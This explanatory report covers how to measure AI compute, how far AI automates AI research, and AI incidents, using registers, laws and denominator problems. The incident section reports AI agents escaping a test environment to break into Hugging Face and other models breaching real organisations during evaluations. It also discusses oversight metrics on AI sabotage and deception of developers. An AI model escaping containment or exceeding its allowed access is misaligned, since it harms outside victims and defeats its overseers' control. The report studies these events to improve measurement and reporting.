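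The first formula already uses training data volume, but each developer splits text into tokens in its own way, so the same library of books can give different totals. Birch's 40 trillion tokens could also be 10 trillion different tokens that the model was trained on four times. The formula uses the 40 trillion figure, but an official who wants to know how much text developers collect needs the 10 trillion figure. The AI Act requires a public summary of training content. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that in August 2026 the Commission's AI Office sent formal requests to more than 30 companies that had not published a detailed summary.

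Training energy is easy to estimate roughly. If each of Birch's 50,000 chips draws 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling, 30 days of training uses 54,000 megawatt-hours. A figure for the chips alone would be lower, and one that included failed runs would be higher. Training energy needs less work to define than total development compute, but it may have to wait, because the note that LexisNexis described listed energy reporting among the Commission's lower priorities for 2026.

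### Is training compute still a good proxy?

Critics of relying on training compute argue that the same amount now produces more capability than it used to, and that developers can now improve a model without much additional training. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that wants a definition based on capabilities, points to more efficient training, distillation, and models that do much of their computing when they answer. If rules depend on training compute, two equally capable models could be treated differently.

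Across 231 language models, those trained with more compute were better at predicting the next token. Training compute also predicts average performance over many tasks, though less strongly, and is unreliable for any single task. Erben and colleagues describe a model with 1.3 billion parameters whose accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems rose from 45 to 68 per cent after extra training that used about 2 per cent of the original compute. Models had previously needed around 34 billion parameters to reach 80 per cent. However, small models like this seem less flexible than larger ones outside the subject they were trained on.

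The case for measuring compute is that a government can't measure the alternatives early enough. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, observes that people often learn what a model can do only after training, or even after release. Developers plan how much compute they will use before training starts. Erben and colleagues think a developer typically knows one to three weeks before the final pre-training begins that a model will cross a compute threshold. Compute providers can help check the figure without seeing the model.

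The two positions conflict less than they appear to, because they assume different uses of training compute. Training compute is a poor measure of what a model can do, and probably getting worse. But to select models for testing before release, a compute threshold only has to include most of the dangerous ones without including too many others. If the duties are light until the results are in, the only harm from including a harmless model is an unnecessary evaluation. The EU threshold brings heavier duties than that, so critics have a better case against the law than against using compute as the measure.

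The threshold would fail as a screen if a dangerous model fell well below it. Erben and colleagues describe how this could happen if developers stopped training larger base models and instead repeatedly improved existing ones with post-training that uses little compute. They saw no sign of this shift in 2025, when training compute was still growing quickly, but the missing figures for closed models make it harder to tell whether it has begun since.

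Under the AI Act, the Commission can classify a model as posing systemic risk even if it was trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, but officials first have to find the model. Erben and colleagues suggest looking for models that perform unusually well for their declared compute, because either the declaration is wrong or the developer has found a more efficient method.

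## Measuring how far AI does AI research

AI systems may help developers with AI research and development (AI R&D), such as finding more efficient ways to train models. This work includes choosing ideas, writing code, running experiments and analysing the results. If AI systems speed it up, better systems arrive sooner and may speed it up further. Sarma and colleagues call this acceleration the leading indicator most relevant to rapid gains in capability. But developers measure it differently, and each may hesitate to be the only one to publish figures, for fear of helping competitors or attracting regulators' attention.

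### Fourteen metrics

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes 14 metrics. The table groups them by what they mainly capture, though several serve more than one purpose. The ratings come from the paper. Feasibility is how easily a company could collect the metric, and sensitivity is how much the company could lose by sharing the results.

| Captures | Metric | Feasibility | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
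| Potential to automate research | AI scores on research tasks | High | Low |
| | Controlled comparisons of people, AI and mixed teams | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| Automation in practice | Staff surveys on AI use and productivity | High | Low |
| | How researchers spend their time | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| | Researcher headcount and performance | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |
| | Division of compute by purpose | Moderate to high | High |
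| | Capital share of R&D spending | High | Moderate |
| Pace of progress | Fall in the compute needed for a given test score | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
| Oversight | Tests of whether safeguards catch deliberate sabotage by AI | Low to moderate | Low to moderate |
| | Tests for misaligned behaviour, such as cheating on tasks | High | Low to moderate |
| | AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Low to moderate | High |
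| | Reviews of defects in AI-generated work | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| | Real attempts by AI to subvert research | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| | Lists of what AI systems may do without approval | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |

Oversight here means understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it, for example by checking AI-written code. Automation can leave more work unchecked because AI systems produce code faster than people can review it, but it can also make checking easier because these systems leave detailed logs. The paper therefore recommends reading the metrics together. If AI takes part in more high-stakes decisions, such as starting a training run, while reviewers find more defects in its work, that is more worrying than either change alone.

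The paper calls three measures of automation in practice relatively straightforward to collect: headcount, the division of compute, and capital share. Companies already keep most of these records. Tracking researchers' time takes somewhat more effort because it requires writing software and dealing with employees' privacy. Controlled comparisons of people with and without AI are harder still, because skilled participants are expensive and results are difficult to compare from one group of participants to the next.

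Reviews of how well oversight worked take the most effort of the oversight metrics. A company has to label which parts of each output came from AI, record who checked them, and wait for defects to appear. People may also reasonably disagree about what counts as a defect in a scientific paper. The paper's ratings aren't entirely consistent. It rates the feasibility of the survey of high-stakes decisions as low to moderate but lists the survey among the easiest starting points for oversight.

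The paper recommends that companies track how much research AI does, how this affects oversight, and whether AI speeds up safety research as much as capabilities research. It recommends that governments set up confidential reporting, possibly as industry totals, starting with data on high-stakes decisions, subversion attempts, the division of compute, and capital share. Research groups and other third parties could estimate headcount and compute use from public sources, and design surveys and time-tracking software for companies.

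### How a company divides its money and compute

Capital share is R&D spending on compute divided by all R&D spending. If the developer of Alder, the invented model from earlier, spends $600 million on compute, $300 million on staff and $100 million on other costs, its capital share is 60 per cent. The share should rise as AI takes over work from people. But if the price of compute halved and nothing else changed, the share would fall to 43 per cent, even though AI was doing just as much of the research.

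Dividing compute by purpose avoids the price problem but requires rules for borderline cases. Suppose an agent, an AI system that carries out tasks in several steps, writes code and starts a small training run to test it. The compute used to run the agent counts as internal use, and the training run counts as an experiment. If the developer then builds the result into Alder, the run's compute could also count as training.

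Anthropic has published a small part of such a breakdown. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 6 per cent of Anthropic's R&D compute went to safety work in one week of July 2026. For R&D that AI itself carried out, the share was about 12 per cent. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic calls these estimates conservative and notes that some safety research depends more on people than on compute. One week is also a short sample, since a large training run starting that week would reduce every other share.

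OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) shows why the breakdown should also separate models. In August 2026, OpenAI placed security restrictions on Astra, its newest model. The following week, computing power for reinforcement learning fell by 59.2 per cent on Astra-class models but rose by 17.2 per cent on other models. The rise offset about 85 per cent of the fall. An official who saw only the Astra figure would have concluded that research had slowed sharply, when most of it had probably moved to other models.

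### The companies' own figures

Several developers have published a headline figure for automation. Google gave its figure on an earnings call, which *Measuring AI R&D Automation* cites. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports the share of merged code (code accepted into the company's shared software) that was written by AI. Anthropic's newer index appears in its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

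| Company | Published figure | What it counts | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 50%, reported for late 2025 | Code generated by AI | All new code at the company |
| Anthropic | Over 80%, May 2026 | Code written by its model Claude | All merged code |
| Anthropic | 26%, August 2026 | AI R&D work that Claude "leads" | All AI R&D work measured |
| OpenAI | "Research intern" reached, September 2026 | Ability to do well-defined research tasks, including some that take a skilled researcher a few days | A target, not a total |
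| OpenAI | 3.1, August 2026 | Eight-hour days of running time by coding agents | Each workday of human labour |

Anthropic's index uses a scale from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). O\*NET is a database that breaks American occupations into tasks, and Epoch AI wanted an equivalent for AI research. The first version lists over sixty tasks and rates each from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI works with little or no human involvement. At level 3, AI "collaborates", doing large chunks of the task under close human direction. At level 4, AI "leads", completing most of it from a general request while a person supervises, corrects and approves. Epoch AI describes its ratings as quite subjective.

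Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records and sorted them into 542 categories of varying detail, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude examined how staff did each kind of task and how far AI was involved, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels. The share of work at level 4 rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August, and no work reached level 5.

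More than 90 per cent of the work was at level 3 or above in August, so at least 64 per cent was at level 3. If a stricter or looser grader moved a tenth of that work across the threshold, the headline figure would change by more than six points. Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to judge AI's work. Human experts could rate a random sample of the same tasks without seeing Claude's ratings, which would show how often their ratings differ from Claude's and in which direction.

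OpenAI's "intern" claim describes what a system can do, not the share of research it actually does. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the figure of 3.1 measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. If an agent spends eight hours on a failed approach, that still counts as a full day of work.

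Suppose five people at Alder's developer work for one day with their AI agents. AI writes 8,000 of the team's 10,000 lines of code (80 per cent) and leads three of the 20 tasks they finish (15 per cent). The agents run for a combined 120 hours, or three agent-workdays per human workday. The ratios between these three measures could differ for a team that worked differently, so no fixed factor converts one into another.

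A shared list of tasks doesn't solve this either. OpenAI also used Epoch AI's list, but to sort the tokens its coding agents produced, and high-level planning was a minimal fraction of them. That fraction would be small even if AI did all the planning, because a decision to cancel a training run may take one paragraph, while the code for the run takes thousands of lines.

### From share of work to speed

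Forecasters mainly want to know how much faster research goes, and a share of work can't tell them that on its own. If AI makes a share *s* of the work *k* times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

1 ÷ ((1 − s) + s ÷ k).

If AI makes 80 per cent of the work in a 100-day project ten times faster, those 80 days shrink to 8 and the other 20 remain. The project then takes 28 days, which is about 3.6 times faster. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would still take 20 days, so the speed-up could never exceed five times.

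This is Amdahl's law, which engineers first used for computers. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic has run into this limit, because people now have so much code to review that reviewing has become the constraint. The last tasks to resist automation therefore matter most. In the example, raising the automated share from 80 to 90 per cent would increase the speed-up from 3.6 to 5.3.

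Work that AI doesn't lead can also matter more to overall speed than work it leads. If the shares in Anthropic's index were shares of working time, making the 26 per cent that Claude leads ten times as fast would make the whole only 1.3 times as fast. If the 64 per cent on which it collaborates also became twice as fast, the whole would be 2.2 times as fast.

The formula assumes that the steps happen one after another and that the amount of work in each stays fixed. In practice, researchers who can code faster may run more experiments instead of finishing sooner, and those experiments need chips. OpenAI expects compute to become a more important limit as other bottlenecks shrink.

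### Has Anthropic's pace doubled?

In September 2026, Anthropic reported no sustained doubling of its pace of progress that it could attribute to AI. The commentator thezvi says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the documentation for its Opus 5.5 model.

METR reached a higher figure after 11 weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data and interviews with about 15 employees. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that scores on Anthropic's index of capability tests had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

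These findings conflict less than they seem to. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI caused 80 per cent of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7. That is short of a doubling, though the interval is wide enough to include one. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold by July.

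The result depends on the tests and models used. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that different ways of analysing the tests give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models reduces the estimate to 1.4. The result also depends on the comparison period. METR compares current progress with March 2024 to October 2025, when growth may have been unusually slow, while a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy refers to progress between 2018 and 2024.

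Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic, which had the right to redact the report, removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions, saying the details could help others go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much.

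OpenAI has proposed perplexity as a measure of progress that every developer could report. It measures how well a model predicts the next token in text that its developer kept out of training, and lower is better. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives the logarithm of perplexity as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for recent models. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi objects that developers use different tokens and test data, and that perplexity captures only pre-training. On OpenAI's figures, GPT-5.2's perplexity was hardly better than that of GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier, because most of the progress in between came from post-training.

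### What staff believe and what a trial found

Anthropic's employees gave much larger estimates than METR's. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal polls, users of the company's best internal model estimated they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because staff gave them with little thought and an individual's productivity gain isn't the same as the whole company's.

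*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, 2025) gives another reason for caution. It reports a controlled trial in which 16 developers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well. The researchers randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. Developers took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI, although they had expected it to cut their time by 24 per cent and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20 per cent.

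The trial was small, used tools that are now far out of date, and didn't involve frontier developers' staff. Its more durable finding is that experienced people misjudged even the direction of the effect.

METR began a larger experiment later in 2025 and described the results in February 2026. Returning participants took an estimated 18 per cent less time with AI and new recruits 4 per cent less, but both confidence intervals included zero. Many developers kept some tasks out of the experiment because they were unwilling to do them without AI. AI probably helped least with the remaining tasks, so the estimated time savings were likely too low, and METR decided to change the design. Trials of this kind get harder to run as AI becomes more useful, because fewer people will agree to work without it.

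### What to collect now and what to define first

Capital share and researcher headcount by team are defined but not collected. Companies could report both from existing accounts and staff records once whoever collects the data has settled details such as whether engineers who build products count as researchers. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* would leave them out. Staff surveys could also start now if every company asked the same questions, as long as readers treat the answers as opinions about speed. The division of compute needs a short set of rules for borderline cases. These are worth the effort because compute is among the easiest inputs to verify, as Anthropic argues in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026).

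Measuring the share of research that AI does needs conceptual work, and choosing how to weight tasks may be the hardest part. In the 100-day project, AI cuts the time for some of the work from 80 days to 8, so that work falls from 80 per cent of the total time to 29 per cent (8 of 28 days). Weighting tasks by current working time would therefore lower AI's measured share as AI got faster. Weights from a fixed base year avoid this, but gradually stop describing what researchers do. Counting each task equally requires no data on time, but treats a one-hour bug fix like a month of experiments.

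A common definition would also need an observable way to distinguish collaborating from leading. One option is to count the human corrections between the first request and the final approval, which OpenAI's data on interventions suggests is feasible. The definition would have to specify who assigns the ratings and how to add new tasks, such as reviewing agents' logs, while keeping results comparable over time. For the pace of progress, developers would have to agree on the tests, the period for comparison and whether to include unreleased models. That last choice already affects estimates for Anthropic. The company published an estimate of 1.7, and METR's estimate was 1.9 after it added unreleased models.

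## Measuring incidents

AI incidents can be measured with a register, a count or a rate. A register is a list of events with some details of each. A count is the number of events that meet a definition in a given period. A rate is that count divided by exposure, the number of occasions on which an incident could have happened. Anyone can look up thousands of AI incidents in online registers, but nobody can say whether AI systems fail more often than they did a year ago, which would require a rate.

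The table sorts these measures into the three working classes for readiness.

| Measure | What it requires | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Register of publicly reported incidents | A rule for admitting events and someone to apply it | Ready |
| Count of serious incidents reported under a law | A legal definition and regular returns from developers | Defined but not collected |
| Count of all incidents | A shared rule for where one event ends and the next begins, and steady coverage | Needs conceptual work |
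| Crash rate of automated road vehicles | Crash reports and miles driven | Ready where reporting is mandatory |
| Incident rate of general-purpose models | A reliable count and the exposure of the same systems | Needs conceptual work |

A register comes first because it is useful even when it is very incomplete. An engineer who reads how another hospital's booking software failed can check her own software for the same fault, even if the register lists only a tenth of all such failures. A count, by contrast, is misleading if coverage changes from year to year. A rate has every fault of the count it is based on and also requires a measure of exposure.

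### How an event gets onto a list

Human editors run the AI Incident Database, a public archive launched in 2020. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, tell editors to ask whether there was a specific event, whether they can identify an AI system, whether that system helped to cause the harm, whether there was actual harm or a credible near miss, and whether at least one source supports the essentials. To judge cause, editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. For example, they would exclude a leak of employees' data from an AI project if ordinary faulty access controls caused it.

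The editors record allegations without investigating each one. They group reports by incident, so ten articles about one crash go into a single entry, along with any later lawsuit over it. Model errors that occur only in testing normally don't qualify as incidents.

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses software to identify incidents in news coverage. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then classify the events that concern AI as incidents, hazards or neither. An incident has led to harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment, while a hazard could plausibly have led to such harm.

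The database's editors and the OECD would classify a near miss differently. If a clerk notices in time that software built on Alder has cancelled hospital appointments, the editors could record the event as an incident because the clerk intervened from outside the system. In the OECD's terms, it would be a hazard. If the booking software had caught its own mistake, the editors would usually leave it out, because a safeguard working as designed does not count as a near miss.

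The OECD's classification also depends on how journalists describe an event. The software changes an event's label from incident to hazard if two of its three articles read more like accounts of a hazard. It adds new articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that the software is likely to treat later ones as a separate event. A comparison with existing entries should catch some of these duplicates.

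Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, reports 362 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2025, up from 233 in 2024. The OECD monitor recorded 435 in January 2026 and averaged 326 a month over six months. At that rate, it would record about 3,900 incidents a year, almost 11 times the database's 2025 total. Stanford HAI prefers the database as its main source because it considers the records more reliable, but notes that manual review is slow and that coverage favours English-language media and prominent events.

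Neither series is easy to compare over time. Editors keep adding older events to the database, so the total for 2024 depends on when someone looks it up. The OECD changed its method in November 2024 and has been reclassifying older entries to match. Its description of the method also gives two figures for the monitor's output, around 10 incidents and hazards a day in one place and 30 in another.

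Comparing each subject's share of coverage avoids some of these problems, since a general rise in reporting affects every subject. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* does this for 14 themes, including child safety, privacy and cyberattacks. But a subject's share can fall while its number of events rises. If 30 of 100 events concern privacy one year and 45 of 200 the next, the share drops from 30 to 22.5 per cent even though the number of privacy events has risen by half.

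### The OECD's reporting form

Both sources depend largely on what reached the public. To supplement news reports, the OECD has designed a common form that anyone could use to report an incident. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) selects 29 items from 88 candidates in four existing frameworks. Ten of these appear in at least three frameworks, and the other 19 fill gaps.

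The form requires only seven items: a title, a description, the AI system's connection to the incident, information about the person reporting, supporting material, severity, and type of harm. This keeps it short, which matters if members of the public are to fill it in. But the date, the country, the name of the AI system and the organisation behind it are optional, so a statistician may be unable to assign a valid report to a quarter, a country or a developer.

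The form's closest item to a measure of exposure is breadth of deployment, which ranges from a pilot project to widespread use across sectors and countries. This item is also optional, and because it is a category, it can't serve as the denominator of an incident rate. Perset and colleagues let each country make more items compulsory. A country that wants incident counts as well as case histories should start by making the date, country and developer compulsory.

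### One attack, 700 agents

A reporting form can't determine where one incident ends and another begins. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, which reviews more than 750 incidents, finds that some patterns of events are structurally ambiguous and that some uncertainty is unavoidable. Several events in 2026 show this ambiguity.

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. How many incidents this counts as depends on the unit of counting.

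| Unit | Number |
|---|---|
| Attack | 1 |
| Companies affected besides OpenAI | At least 2 |
| Agents taking part | About 700 |
| Actions by the agents | About 17,600 |

Fortune (2026) reports the number of actions and adds that most failed. The AI Incident Database records the whole attack as one incident, *Incident 1604*, with 12 reports attached, one of which describes a compromised customer account at a second company. Counting each agent separately would have added nearly twice as many incidents as the database recorded in 2025.

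It makes sense to count the whole attack as one incident because the agents worked together, just as a burglary by five people is one burglary. Under Atherton and McGregor's similar rule, a coordinated campaign can be one incident if it has the same actors, tools, targets and objective. Editors may add a separate entry for part of a campaign if that part has, for instance, its own victim and date, but they should not create an entry for every post or target.

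The unit affects a rate even more, because the numerator and denominator must count the same thing. METR's investigation in August found that the 700 agents were among about 1,200 in the evaluation, so about 58 per cent of the agents took part. The share of evaluations that led to an attack was one out of however many OpenAI ran that year. Dividing one attack by 1,200 agents would give a small number that measures neither share.

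Anthropic's case is less clear. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), three of Anthropic's models broke into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. This is three incidents if counted by victim but only one if counted by disclosure. Counting by cause might also give one, if the same setup mistake explains all three breaches. The exclusion for errors inside testing doesn't apply, because the harm reached outsiders.

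If the breaches happened in separate tests, it is better to count them as three incidents, since each could have happened without the others. A note of their common cause would stop readers from treating them as independent failures. The AI Incident Database instead recorded a single incident for a September event in which OpenAI's agents reportedly posted users' images to outside websites, although the entry's title mentions 53 instances.

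A workable rule would be to count each connected chain of events as one incident, and to record the numbers of victims, AI systems and individual instances in separate fields so that analysts who prefer another unit could recalculate the total. Analysts would still have to judge which events are connected, so the rule would have to pass the two-analyst readiness test described earlier.

### What developers must report

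Until recently, developers could mostly decide whether to disclose an incident. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) lists four things that any reporting system has to specify: which events people must report, what information they must give, who must or may report, and who receives the reports. The main laws in Europe and the United States differ on these points.

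| Law | In force | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | August 2025 | Serious incident | Without undue delay | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | No public register required |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system | Serious incident | 15 days at most, 10 for a death, 2 for the gravest cases | Authority of the country where it happened | No public register required |
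| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery, 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | Office of Emergency Services | Anonymised yearly summary from 2027 |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Safety incident at a large frontier developer | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Yearly report by the office |

High-risk systems are those used in sensitive areas such as recruitment, education and critical infrastructure. The duties covering them were due to start in August 2026, but The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that in July an amending law postponed them. For general-purpose models, the Code of Practice sets specific deadlines for reporting "without undue delay". Signatories have two days to send a first report on a serious disruption of critical infrastructure,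 five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

The figures these laws produce cannot be added together, because the laws define incidents differently. The EU's definition of a serious incident covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights. California's definition is much narrower. It covers death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model's parameters or after a developer loses control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk, which in the law means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over a billion dollars of damage. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

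Under that wording, a breach of another company's systems that injured nobody and did limited damage would count only if it involved such deception. California's first summary could therefore correctly report no critical safety incidents for 2026, even though the attack on Hugging Face was among the year's most prominent AI incidents. Readers will need to know the definition before they treat the number as reassuring.

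One incident may also have to be reported to several authorities. If each authority publishes a total without names, a reader who adds the totals will count the incident more than once. A shared reference number for each incident would prevent this without identifying the developer. Bommasani and colleagues want governments to consolidate reporting because people tire of sending the same information through several processes.

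Most of these triggers require actual harm, so official counts will mostly exclude near misses. Aviation has a separate channel for these, in which NASA collects confidential safety reports on behalf of the aviation regulator, an arrangement that encourages people to report. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) examines nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries and considers voluntary channels alongside mandatory thresholds. Such channels also depend on protecting reporters' data, which the next section covers.

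### When the government learns of an event

Reports of incidents can arrive months after the event. An incident involving Medicare, the American public health insurance programme mainly for older people, happened in June 2026. The government learned of it in September, between 63 and 121 days later.

A long gap between an incident and its report doesn't show on its own that a company missed a deadline, because legal deadlines usually run from discovery. A company that discovered the incident after two months and reported it within two weeks had a detection problem, while one that discovered it at once and waited was unwilling to report it. A useful record therefore includes the dates of the incident, its discovery and the report.

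The date used also determines which period an incident is counted in. An April-to-June count published in July would have missed the Medicare event, and a count by reporting date would have put it in the wrong quarter. There is a smaller discrepancy for the attack on Hugging Face, which the AI Incident Database dates 11 July, whereas OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026) files it under 25 July.

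Statisticians can correct for late reports once they have a few years of data on when reports arrive. Suppose that one month after a quarter ends, officials have usually received 40 per cent of the final number of reports. If they have 30 reports at that point, the best estimate of the final number is 30 ÷ 0.4 = 75. The estimate will be too high if a new law has made developers report faster, so agencies should publish the early count as well and revise both on a fixed schedule.

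### Three ways to double a count

Suppose that reports do arrive on time and everyone agrees on the unit. The number of reported incidents is still the product of four things:

reported count = exposure × incident rate × share detected × share reported.

Suppose customers give Alder's agents 10 million tasks in a year and ten in every million cause an incident, for a total of 100 incidents. Someone notices half of them, and 40 per cent of those 50 lead to a report, so the register gains 20 entries. The next year it gains 40 entries.

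| | Tasks | Incidents per million tasks | Share detected | Share reported | Reported count | Reports per million tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 10 million | 10 | 50% | 40% | 20 | 2 |
| Use doubles | 20 million | 10 | 50% | 40% | 40 | 2 |
| Failures double | 10 million | 20 | 50% | 40% | 40 | 4 |
| Reporting doubles | 10 million | 10 | 50% | 80% | 40 | 4 |

If recorded incidents involving Alder have doubled because use has doubled, Alder is as safe as before on each task, though there are twice as many people to compensate. If they have doubled because Alder fails twice as often per task, the developer may have to withdraw the latest version. If they have doubled because twice the share of incidents is reported, nothing has got worse and officials know more than they did. An increase in reporting is quite likely in any state where a new reporting law has just taken effect.

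In *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, Santoro (2026) calls the lack of a denominator the most important unsolved measurement problem in AI governance. He argues that a doubled count could mean worse systems, better reporting, better detection or more use, and that without a denominator the data look the same in each case. The same applies to the rise from 233 to 362 incidents in the AI Incident Database. If the use of AI grew by more than 55 per cent in 2025 and the database captured the same share of incidents, incidents became rarer relative to use.

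As the last column of the table shows, dividing by tasks separates growth in use from the other two causes, but worse systems and better reporting both give four reports per million tasks. Telling those two apart requires measuring detection and reporting directly, for instance by checking a random sample of the developer's logs for unreported incidents. Without such checks, a developer that monitors its agents closely could appear more dangerous than one that doesn't.

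Surveys can give a rough incident rate, with the number of organisations asked as the denominator. In a survey by the AI Index and the consultancy McKinsey, the share of organisations reporting an AI incident was 8 per cent in both 2024 and 2025. But among those that had incidents, the share with three to five rose from 30 to 50 per cent, according to Stanford HAI. Incidents may thus have become more frequent at the same minority of firms. The answers depend on what managers knew and would admit, and the rates do not adjust for growth in each firm's use of AI.

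### Miles driven, and what to use elsewhere

Incident rates are easier to measure for road vehicles. In the United States, mandatory reports record crashes, and companies know how far their vehicles travel. If one company's automated cars crash 40 times in 20 million miles and another's crash 15 times in 5 million, the first has more crashes but a lower rate, two per million miles compared with three.

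Miles driven work well as the denominator for crash rates because distance is a reasonable measure of the opportunity to crash, vehicles record it automatically, and a serious crash is hard to hide. A mile in a crowded city is riskier than a mile on an empty motorway, but analysts can compare miles driven in similar conditions. Analysts have measured air safety the same way for decades. The AI Incident Database cites an 81-fold fall in deaths per passenger mile since 1970. If passenger miles had grown tenfold, annual deaths would have fallen only about eightfold, and the count alone would have hidden most of the improvement.

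In most other uses of AI, nobody records the equivalent of miles. For deepfakes, the denominator could be the number of synthetic files people create or the number of people who see them, but no registry exists for either. For recruitment, Santoro cites an estimate that 99 per cent of the 500 largest American companies use software to track applicants, but this doesn't measure how many hiring decisions AI influences.

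Healthcare has better records but several possible denominators. Suppose AI contributes to 20 harmful events at a hospital in a year.

| Denominator | Number | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs from AI systems | 2 million | 1 per 100,000 |
| Clinical decisions made with AI advice | 50,000 | 4 per 10,000 |
| Patient visits with any AI involvement | 10,000 | 2 per 1,000 |

A count of AI outputs includes hundreds per stay that no doctor sees, while a count of visits treats a trivial use of AI the same as a decisive one. Santoro thinks hospitals could count AI-assisted decisions if electronic records marked them consistently, which most don't yet do. He also wants the figures broken down by race, gender and insurance status, because an acceptable average can hide a much higher rate for one group. Even a well-measured rate wouldn't show that AI caused the harm. That would require a comparison with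 similar patients treated without AI.

For frontier models, the best denominator for an incident rate depends on the type of incident. Cases of agents exceeding their instructions are best counted per hour of running time, because a longer run gives an agent more opportunities. Harmful advice may be better counted per conversation or per user. Developers have most of these numbers for models that run on their own service, and could report them by broad type of use. They would have to include internal testing, because customer figures alone would have left out every agent in the attack on Hugging Face. For models that anyone can download, the amount of use will remain a guess.

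### Estimating what two registers miss

Comparing two lists can show how much both leave out. Ecologists use the method to estimate the number of fish in a lake: they catch some, mark them, release them, and see how many of a second catch carry marks. For incidents, the formula is

total ≈ first count × second count ÷ overlap.

Suppose one register lists 200 incidents, another lists 150, and 60 appear in both. The second register then contains 30 per cent of the incidents in the first. If it also contains 30 per cent of all incidents, the total is 150 ÷ 0.3 = 500. The two registers together list 200 + 150 − 60 = 290 different incidents, so about 210 are in neither. Chance alone would give the estimated total a 95 per cent margin of error of roughly 80 either way.

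The calculation assumes that appearing in one register doesn't make an incident more likely to appear in the other. That assumption fails if both registers draw on the same newspapers. Suppose 1,000 incidents occurred and newspapers covered 300. One register picks up 200 of the 300, the other independently picks up 150, and on average 100 appear in both. The formula gives 200 × 150 ÷ 100 = 300, which is the correct number of incidents in the newspapers but excludes the 700 they didn't cover.

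The OECD monitor works from news articles and the AI Incident Database relies heavily on journalism, so both are likely to include prominent incidents and miss obscure ones. This is a serious obstacle to estimating the total number of incidents from the overlap between them, because the estimate would be too low, perhaps by a large factor.

Failed matches cause the opposite error. If an analyst in the first example recognised only 40 of the 60 shared incidents, the estimate would rise from 500 to 750. Software that matched entries by date and number of agents could easily treat the two entries for the attack on Hugging Face, which are dated two weeks apart, as separate incidents. Analysts have to read the entries, or the registers need common reference numbers.

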